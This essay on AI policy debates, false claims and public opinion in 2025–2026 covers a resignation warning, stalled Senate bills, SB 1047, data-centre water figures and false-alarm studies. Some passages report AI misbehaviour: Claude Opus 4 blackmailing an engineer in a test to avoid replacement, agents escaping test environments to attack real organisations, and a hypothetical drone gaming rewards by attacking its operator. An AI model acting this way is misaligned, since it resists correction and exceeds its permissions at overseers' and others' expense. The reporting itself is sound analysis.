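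If so, Coxon's literal claim is true, because the developers are sincere. Ball mainly objects to the audience's next step, which is to conclude that the danger must be real because the developers believe in it. He is right to question that inference, because training a language model teaches someone a lot about language models, but nobody has any experience of superintelligence. He is less convincing when he says that the real counter-argument is about framing and not about the probabilities, since a reader who wants to know how worried to be needs an argument about the risk itself. Journalists also asked more questions than he acknowledges. Axios got Coxon to discuss his equity and to admit that he had not seen Anthropic cut corners.

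### The Senate bill and the White House accord

Senators were already writing a bill when the thread appeared. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". His partners were Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the two sides disagreed about how far it should go.

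On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. paddo also quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But on 14 September President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*.

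Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the main idea under negotiation was a "duty of care". Under this proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering a role for the federal courts if the government wanted to block a model it considered unsafe, and a ban on states enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". Trump had said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign the bill.

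On 16 September a coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published. The coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, and wanted states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. The senators' plan for government auditors partly met the demand for audits. But a duty to take "reasonable" steps might leave companies to decide much of what safety requires, and the senators also proposed limiting state laws, which the coalition had asked Congress not to do.

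The signatories worded their warning more carefully than Coxon had. They wrote of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and cited the whistleblowers and that summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. The coalition included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, so the language of existential risk had spread well beyond the groups that specialise in it. The signatories mentioned safety rules for children's use of chatbots only in a list of further measures that deserved attention. Critics of extinction warnings fear that such warnings crowd out other concerns in institutions, and this is a small sign of that, although a letter about the most advanced models would naturally concentrate on their risks.

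On the same day, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. The House had been due to meet for only four more days before a six-week recess. Some members circulated a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to call them back early. Johnson answered on *Meet the Press* that AI was very important but not something Congress could rush, and that the United States had to avoid losing its lead over China.

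On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said no committee would take up a bill before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the earliest opportunity would be the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. The article came 19 days after the report that a bill might appear the following week.

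That day Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord left open future regulation but consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump described his approach as encouraging "self-policing". The accord resembled the stopgap Coxon had recommended on television, but he had wanted the stopgap to give Congress time to write lasting rules, and Congress had just put off writing them.

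Most of the obstacles had little to do with whether Coxon was right. Congress would have had just as little time if every developer had signed his thread, and senators who accepted the danger could still disagree about state laws. The exception was Trump, who told reporters that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". His disagreement with Coxon was about the future, so no adviser could have settled it for him in a week, the way Reagan's general answered his question after *WarGames*.

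### The elections and the plans for 2027

In September, many Democrats were already treating AI as a task for 2027. On 3 November they won both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats had won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. They thought voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI.

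The poll is poor evidence of a mandate on extinction. Its question combined AI with data centres, which were unpopular with their neighbours for reasons such as noise. A voter angry about a nearby data centre would have given the same answer as one afraid of superintelligence. The poll also doesn't show how many people changed their vote because of AI.

Even with these majorities, Democrats cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Cruz, at least, told AP in November that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. He also said in the article, carried by WFTV, that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

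Some Democrats felt the same way about their own committees. In the House, incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Democratic leader to support a new committee and have a plan ready for the first day. Chris Van Hollen backed the idea but lost on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had not said whether he supported it.

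Lawmakers made more progress on the content of a bill. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, was rewriting her FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her new version would also expand reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement. The last provision addressed the self-improvement Coxon had warned about, although OpenAI had also cited self-improvement when it asked for national rules the day after his thread. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original bill with her, had not accepted the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

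In early December, the AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law. Lawmakers were considering federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and the kill switch. They still disagreed about state laws.

By then a spying scandal involving the chip maker Nvidia had given them another reason to act quickly. The story broke on 29 October, and within about a month Johnson and the leading House Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries, had both supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Several export bills were already written, and both leaders wanted tighter limits on sales to China. In September, a bill on extinction risk had neither a finished draft nor the support of both leaders, although the resignation thread had received 169 million views.

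### What the thread caused

The thread almost certainly increased Congress's attention to AI for at least a few weeks. Dozens of members responded to it by name or within days of it, and House Democrats met in private to discuss AI the following Tuesday. But much else happened that week. On 9 September Anthropic published a detailed report on its own hacking incidents, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI that day about the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Other lawmakers had been writing to the company about the attack for weeks.

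Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 offers a rough comparison. Sharma, who had led a safety research team there, wrote that the "world is in peril". He was more senior than Coxon and his warning was just as short, but it did not produce a comparable reaction in Congress. By September the public knew that AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked real companies. Coxon wrote that "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible. The incidents probably explain a good part of the response, but not all of it, since the attack had been public since July and detailed reports had come out in August. Coxon also gave a date, and several of his colleagues publicly agreed with him, which may have made his warning harder to ignore.

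Coxon's influence on the companies is just as hard to isolate. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the thread and looks like a response to it, but Altman said that slowing the frontier had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so the idea was around before Coxon resigned. Coxon may have hastened the public calls for a slowdown, and through them the accord.

No federal law on AI safety had resulted by early December. The accord could still count as a safety outcome if the companies appoint independent auditors and act on the auditors' findings, but signing it does not by itself change any precaution or binding rule. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told AP in September that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Congress had just had such a moment, but the talks stalled two weeks later.

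Polls show little sudden change in public opinion either. Reuters and Ipsos asked the same question before and after the thread. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August. The later poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the earlier one had the same margin, the difference has a margin of about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives at the end of September, little changed from March.

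Fear of extinction was already widespread. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) describes a Politico poll from 13 to 15 September 2026 in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this. The questions were worded too differently to treat the ten-point gap as a rise. In the Quinnipiac poll, taken three weeks after Coxon's thread, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%), which was Coxon's fear.

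Opinion has moved more over several years, and mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). One thread can't explain a change measured over three years. But if the gap keeps growing, party loyalty will make later warnings less effective, as it did with corrections of Trump's claims, and a bill that needs Republican votes will be harder to pass.

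The warnings may have changed what people in Britain do. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four people said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, though most of these had only cut down. People are unreliable judges of their own habits, particularly after weeks of alarming news, and usage figures from the companies would show whether their use had fallen. Using AI less would be a useful precaution for anyone who had been trusting a chatbot with tasks it does badly, but it does next to nothing about the danger Hubinger described, which depends on what companies build.

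## False and disputed claims in AI law-making

California's 2024 debate over SB 1047 is useful for studying whether false claims change what a law says. The bill's author amended it while opponents were making claims about it, so anyone can compare the claims with the drafts. Debates in Congress cannot be used this way because Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December 2026.

### Jail for developers under SB 1047

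State Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, such as a weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing more than $500 million in damage. An earlier draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, also required developers to certify each year, "under penalty of perjury", that they were complying.

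Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter against the bill. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz described the same clause more carefully, warning that developers could be jailed for perjury if they misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new regulator.

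Wiener (2024) called the Y Combinator claim "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a developer's honest mistake or wrong prediction would not qualify. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) gives the same interpretation of the law and adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent is hard to prove.

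Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded in its August reply that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct. But the firm argued that company officers would have to swear to judgments about harms nobody can measure, and might fear prosecution for leaving out some unlikely disaster. It expected their lawyers to tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. This is a much better argument than Y Combinator's. It also means that a false belief about the law could deter developers even if no prosecutor ever used the law, so people who spread the jail claim were adding to the deterrent effect they complained about.

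On 15 August Wiener removed the perjury penalty (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill created "no new criminal liability". Developers who lied to the state would face only the existing civil penalties for false documents.

The false claim may have contributed to this change, but Andreessen Horowitz had also asked for it with a more accurate argument. Brookings thinks the change might not matter much, since perjury convictions are rare.

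A different misreading probably had more effect on the bill's text. Critics said developers would have to prove that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called virtually impossible. The draft required only "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", and Brookings judges that the misreading was likely part of the reason. Courts have long applied the reasonable care standard, but it probably requires less of developers.

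Even so, the amendment Brookings considers most significant did not depend on a false claim. The AI company Anthropic had asked that California's attorney general be able to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, not over careless practices beforehand, and Wiener largely agreed. This change weakened the bill more than the claim about jail did.

One disputed criticism made the bill clearer. The bill required developers to be able to shut their models down. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that this "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, because nobody can switch off a model that others have downloaded. Wiener said the requirement had never covered such copies. Brookings found the drafting ambiguous, since one passage referred to any covered model without qualification. The final version specified that the requirement applied only to models the developer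 controlled.

*Lies and deception*, Lovely's fierce attack on the Andreessen Horowitz campaign, traces what later happened to such claims. Several Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would make companies follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the guidance had come out in July and that the bill did not make it compulsory. Nancy Pelosi then cited Li and the congressional letter when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the letter. An official who received all four objections might have thought they were independent, although the later ones relied partly on the earlier ones.

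The legislature passed the bill anyway, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to LegiPlex. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His veto message (Newsom, 2024) did not mention jail or perjury, as the clause had been removed six weeks earlier. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

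Opponents had spent months claiming that the bill would burden start-ups and students. Newsom's published reasons suggest that this false claim did not persuade him, because he complained that the bill applied only to the largest models. However, governors do not always publish all their reasons. The campaign may also have worked by making the bill look controversial, whether or not anyone believed the details.

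Newsom set up an expert group after the veto, and Wiener wrote a successor bill, SB 53. According to the California State Senate, SB 53 turned AI companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It still identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Newsom had criticised that kind of threshold in 2024, so this objection probably did not decide the veto by itself. In October 2025, Newsom also signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

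SB 53 also forbids developers to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes that exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. California thus fines developers for dishonesty but not for honest error. Wiener had said the perjury clause would make the same distinction, though its penalty was prison.

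### The water that data centres use

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, often use water for cooling. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a proposed Google data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, could need more than 1,000 times as much water as the town's population. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, challenged the figure (Undark, 2025).

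Hao told Masley in her first reply that her source was a document from the local water agency. It gave the residents' annual consumption as about 5.1 million litres, but the agency had written litres where it meant cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger. For a population of 88,000, the printed figure works out at 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a glass of water. Hao (2025) accepted that this kind of check would have caught the error. Google had told the government that the site could draw 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. This is 1.045 times the residents' 5.10 billion, so Hao corrected her sentence to say that the data centre could use more water than the town.

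In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley puts the ratio of the data centre's water use to the city's far lower, at about 0.22, because he does not assume that the data centre would run at its permitted maximum. Hao answered that researchers have no agreed discount to apply to an unbuilt site, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked to raise the limit at three data centres in Spain by 48%. The original error was a factor of 1,000. The remaining difference, a factor of about five, comes from a disagreement about whether to report what a company may use or what it probably will use.

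Hao corrected a second passage, about how much water AI might need worldwide by 2027. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year, but the estimate was for water withdrawn. Much of the water withdrawn returns to a river or sewer, while consumed water mostly evaporates.

Willison's *The AI water issue is fake* quotes Masley's estimate that all US data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023. That was about 0.2% of national consumption, and most of it supported the internet in general rather than AI. The industry has grown quickly since then, so the figure is dated. It is also a poor guide to the effect on any particular town, because a small share of the nation's water can be a large share of one aquifer.

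Bad figures continued to circulate after Hao's correction. In May 2026, KCUR's *Want to pack a public meeting in Kansas?* (2026) said that each 100-word AI prompt uses roughly a 16.9-ounce bottle of water. This resembles a 2024 Washington Post estimate, but that estimate was for GPT-4 writing a 100-word email, not for a 100-word prompt. In August 2025, Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres, about 1/1,900 of the bottle. Google left out the water used to generate its electricity, but that could explain only a small part of the gap.

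Some errors favour the data centres. Triple Oak Power wants to build one near Garden City in western Kansas that would use 600 million gallons of water a year. KCUR's *An AI data center project for western Kansas might use less water* (2026) compares this to the use of a town of 2,000 people, which would mean that each resident used about 820 gallons a day, compared with about 42 in Cerrillos. The article also makes a more helpful comparison. According to the company, farmers on the same land now pump five times as much for irrigation, so replacing them with the data centre could relieve the shrinking aquifer.

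People who want to check their beliefs about data centres often cannot get the figures they need. In KCUR's *Kansans fear impacts of data centers despite promise of economic benefits* (2026), Emma Uridge of the Kansas Health Institute says that there are few ways to find out how much water a project uses, and that non-disclosure agreements are common. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 that would make data centres disclose their water and energy use.

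### What voters restricted in November 2026

On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on measures about data centres. Counts differ, but National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written after all the votes were in, reports 41 measures, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before officials approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

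Press accounts made the results sound more sweeping. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) refers to bans, but the article mentions complete bans in at least six places, not in all ten states. In most of the ten, individual towns held the votes rather than the whole state. According to National Law Review, the most common measure was a cap on electrical demand, usually 25 megawatts. Others required voters' consent for large projects or paused construction for periods such as 180 days.

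If false claims about water had been the main cause, more of these rules would probably limit water use. A survey by Ohio Northern University also points to electricity. Its researcher Keith Durkin told FOX 2 Detroit (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026) that worries about electric bills and the grid were equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas, and 57% of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and megawatt caps. In northern Florida, an organiser who knocked on doors told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

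This evidence is only suggestive. A voter worried about water would also have voted for a megawatt cap if that was the only measure on the ballot, since a smaller data centre generally needs less water. The drafters had practical reasons for their choice of unit. Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping From Angry and Organized* reports that lawyers from the campaign group Conserve Ohio wrote the 25-megawatt measure for residents of Upper Sandusky. According to National Law Review, critics doubt that the number has a clear technical basis, because it relies on outdated figures for the size of an average data centre. Voters may therefore have been right about the grid and still adopted an arbitrary limit.

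Opponents also had reasons that correcting claims about water would not address. HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) lists noise, pollution, lost farmland, tax breaks and secret negotiations with officials. Some activists objected to AI itself, because it might replace workers or even kill everyone. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* argues that the complaint about water stands in for other grievances. That is probably true for some people, but people in western Kansas have good reason to worry about water itself, because the economy there depends on a shrinking aquifer.

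One Kansas measure did set its limit by water use, with a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day. Only another public vote can reverse it. The project near Garden City would use about 1.6 million gallons a day, so a rule like this would block it and keep the irrigation it would replace, which uses five times as much. In a town with no irrigated land to replace, the same rule could save water. For a sensible decision here, a correct figure for how much water the site would otherwise use would matter more than the national total or the water used by one prompt.

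Later rules have been more specific. In early December, commissioners in Leavenworth County, Kansas, set noise limits and required developers to plan for removing a data centre at the end of its life. The Kansas Livestock Association held discussions among members and invited industry speakers before adopting a policy. According to HPPR's *Kansas livestock producers, Leavenworth County join movement to restrict data center development* (2026), the association asked for compliance with existing water law and encouraged cooling systems that recycle their water. Neither group needed to settle the dispute over *Empire of AI* before acting.

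### The drone simulation that never took place

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for each missile site it destroyed. A human operator had to give final approval. He said that the drone killed the operator when refused permission, and that after its trainers penalised this, it attacked the communication tower instead.

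Suppose the drone finds ten sites worth ten points each and the operator forbids three of the attacks. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if nobody can stop it. A penalty of 1,000 points for killing the operator makes that option worse than obeying, but the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the tower, because the designers have penalised only one way of escaping control.

The story spread on 1 June, when DroneXL (2023) and other outlets reported it as a real test. The War Zone compared it to the *Terminator* films. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* reports that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a notice that the Royal Aeronautical Society added to its website on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke"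 and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military.

The false version kept circulating after the correction. PolitiFact was still checking it as an Instagram claim on 5 June, and in 2025 PC Gamer's article still had a passage describing the simulation as something that had happened. Hamilton stood by the warning. In a statement the society emailed to Vice, he said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

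He has a point, since the argument about badly chosen rewards does not depend on whether anyone ran the test. But a thought experiment cannot show whether a real drone would learn the strategy, or how often. An official who believed the Air Force already had a system that attacked its operators in training might have demanded an end to the programme, while one who heard the correction had a reason to ask for tests.

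The story made headlines, but any effect on law is hard to find. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, four months before Hamilton's talk, already required human judgment over the use of force. The story was also corrected within about a day, faster than legislators usually act, because one institution knew whether the simulation had taken place and was willing to say so.

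### What a model did in a blackmail test

The best-known story of this kind from 2025 was about a real test. In May, Anthropic published a system card, a report on safety tests, for its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

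The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only use blackmail or accept replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

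TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". Someone who read only that could easily have thought that real engineers had tried to switch off a working system and been threatened. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", was more accurate but also left out the invented company and the restricted choice. Both articles explained that the scenario was fictional, so, as with METR's chart, anyone who read past the first line could find the qualifications.

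The missing detail matters because the 84% is the rate of blackmail in one contrived situation, not in ordinary use. If one deployment in 100,000 put the model in a similar position, the overall rate would be below one in 100,000. The test shows that the model could behave this way, but nobody knows how often similar situations arise, so the result can't be used to estimate how likely a customer is to see it.

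The researchers had not told the model to blackmail anyone, so it would be just as wrong to dismiss the result on that ground. In a follow-up the next month, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and found similar behaviour in many of them. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This difference makes it harder to believe that the model was merely playing along with an obvious exercise.

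Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards were not a response to the blackmail.

The incidents that developers must report under California's SB 53 include a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, a distinction that the headlines had left out. The press coverage may have made legislators more interested in such behaviour, though nothing in the law's text shows that. If it did, the people who wrote the definition still got the detail right, as one would expect from Kingdon's account of specialists.

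### "Rogue" or "misconfigured"

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments during security tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. Many reports said that the agents had gone "rogue". An opinion article in Dossier objected that the word leads people to imagine that mere software has a will of its own. According to the article, investigators had traced every publicly examined case to a badly secured test environment. The article concluded that people should ask what the system had access to, and should address the problem through engineering, such as access controls and monitoring, rather than new regulation.

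The objection to the word "rogue" is partly fair, because it can suggest consciousness, which none of these incidents demonstrated. But researchers who worry about loss of control do not need to assume that AI is conscious. The imaginary drone attacks its operator because of a scoring rule, so it would be equally dangerous with or without feelings.

"Misconfigured" is also an incomplete description, because it explains how an agent could reach the internet but not always what the agent did there. The set-up mistake explains most of what happened if the agent was told to attack a practice system and an open connection led it to a real one. But if the agent looked for a way out and chose a target nobody had given it, its behaviour needs an explanation too.

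If 5% of tests leave a connection open by mistake, and agents misuse 20% of the connections they find, then 1% of tests end in a break-in. Halving either number would reduce this to 0.5%, so better security and better-behaved models would both help, and the choice between them depends on what each costs. But the two numbers may not stay independent. As agents get better at finding flaws, more environments will turn out to be open even if engineers are no more careless than before.

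The inference from "misconfigured" to "no regulation" is even weaker. The access controls that the Dossier article recommends already existed, and leading companies had failed to use them properly. That failure supports compulsory security standards at least as well as it supports leaving the companies alone.

Members of Congress have proposed remedies to suit each description. The table matches the descriptions with bills discussed in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. None of these bills had become law.

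| Description of the incidents | Remedy it suggests | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment was misconfigured | Security standards for organisations that use AI agents | Stop Rogue AI Act |
| The agents went rogue | A technical means of shutting systems down, and a power to order it | AI Kill Switch Act |
| The company was negligent | Lawsuits against developers and operators | AI Agent Accountability Act; CLAIM Act |
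| Outsiders know too little about what happened | Compulsory incident reports and independent audits | FRONTIER Act |

Representative Josh Gottheimer put "rogue" in the title of his bill (first row), but its provisions would also suit someone who preferred the word "misconfigured". The bill directs a federal standards agency to write rules for the secure use of agents, with several layers of protection in case one fails. The dramatic word may help attract support, and it has not distorted the remedy.

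In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 called its shutdown clause a "kill switch" to make it sound alarming, and Wiener called the phrase "evocative but misleading". Two years later, Ted Lieu chose the same phrase as the name of a bill he wants Congress to pass. Wiener won a House seat in November and may have to vote on Lieu's bill.

Wording could affect the law more directly through legal definitions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. To apply the first criterion to an agent that had escaped from a test, an official would need to know whether the agent had defeated the security or found a connection that someone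 had left open. The official could not learn this from a label such as "rogue" or "misconfigured" and would need a detailed record of what the agent did.

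## What false alarms do to later warnings

A false claim that doesn't change the law may still do harm later if people remember it when they hear the next warning. Suppose one AI release in ten is dangerous, and a critic warns about 90% of the dangerous releases and 30% of the safe ones. Out of 100 releases, she warns about 9 dangerous ones and 27 safe ones, so a release she warns about has a 25% chance of being dangerous (9 in 36). A second critic also warns about 90% of the dangerous releases, but he warns about 60% of the safe ones. That is 9 dangerous releases and 54 safe ones, so a release he warns about has only about a 14% chance of being dangerous (9 in 63).

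An audience that takes precautions when the chance of danger is at least 20% will heed the first critic and ignore the second. He recognised as many dangerous releases as she did, but those releases go ahead without precautions because he also raised 54 false alarms. With these numbers, the audience stops listening once a critic warns about more than 40% of the safe releases. A critic may therefore exaggerate a little without losing any influence, but lose all of it by exaggerating slightly more. If the possible harm were bad enough to justify precautions at a 12% chance of danger, the audience would heed both critics.

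The second critic may also cause listeners to ignore the first. Suppose each critic comments on a separate set of 100 releases, and listeners don't remember who said what. They have heard 99 warnings, of which 18 (about 18%) were correct, so they ignore both critics.

All this assumes that people keep some kind of tally and act on it. Researchers have tested that assumption mostly with weather warnings.

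### Tornadoes and hurricanes

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, the same share as for the first critic's warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared areas with different false alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A false alarm rate one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much areas typically differ) was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

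Forecasters can avoid false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the benefit of fewer false alarms and the harm from missed tornadoes and shorter notice roughly cancel out, so forecasters could not save lives by requiring more or less evidence before issuing a warning. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have since raised their threshold for warning, and Simmons sees merit in the change.

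In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked residents within a month of the event what they did when they heard the warning, which casualty figures don't show. In counties with a higher share of false alarms, people were less likely to seek more information, protect their property or take shelter. But they did not seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated the frequency in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their impression of the frequency also did not predict what they did. It is hard to see how a record of false alarms could keep people from sheltering if they hadn't noticed that record, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

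In four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Asked how they would respond after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them.

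People may remember themselves as more careful than they were, and the respondents' predictions about their own behavior may be wrong. Deaths are much harder to misreport, so the casualty study is better evidence that false alarms do harm, though it does not show why.

Studies of hurricanes have mostly found that false alarms have little effect on how people respond to later warnings. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both then came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports interviews with 271 residents of two coastal towns less than two weeks after Fran. About 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm, so the first false alarm did not keep people at home. When asked about the next hurricane, 21% said they would stay. Of these, 81% had not left for either storm, and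 only a few blamed false alarms.

Dow and her colleague Susan Cutter concluded that officials had still lost a good deal of credibility. Residents considered the Weather Channel more reliable than the governor's office. People left anyway because they could follow the storm's strength and direction for themselves. But the researchers had no survey from before Bertha, so they could not measure how credible residents had found the officials before then.

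### An experiment with icy roads

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, studied false alarms in a controlled experiment. Students played the manager of a road-maintenance company for 60 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer aid advised the students, and LeClerc varied how readily it recommended salting. Each version had 18 frosts.

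| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | Share that were false alarms | Frosts it missed | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

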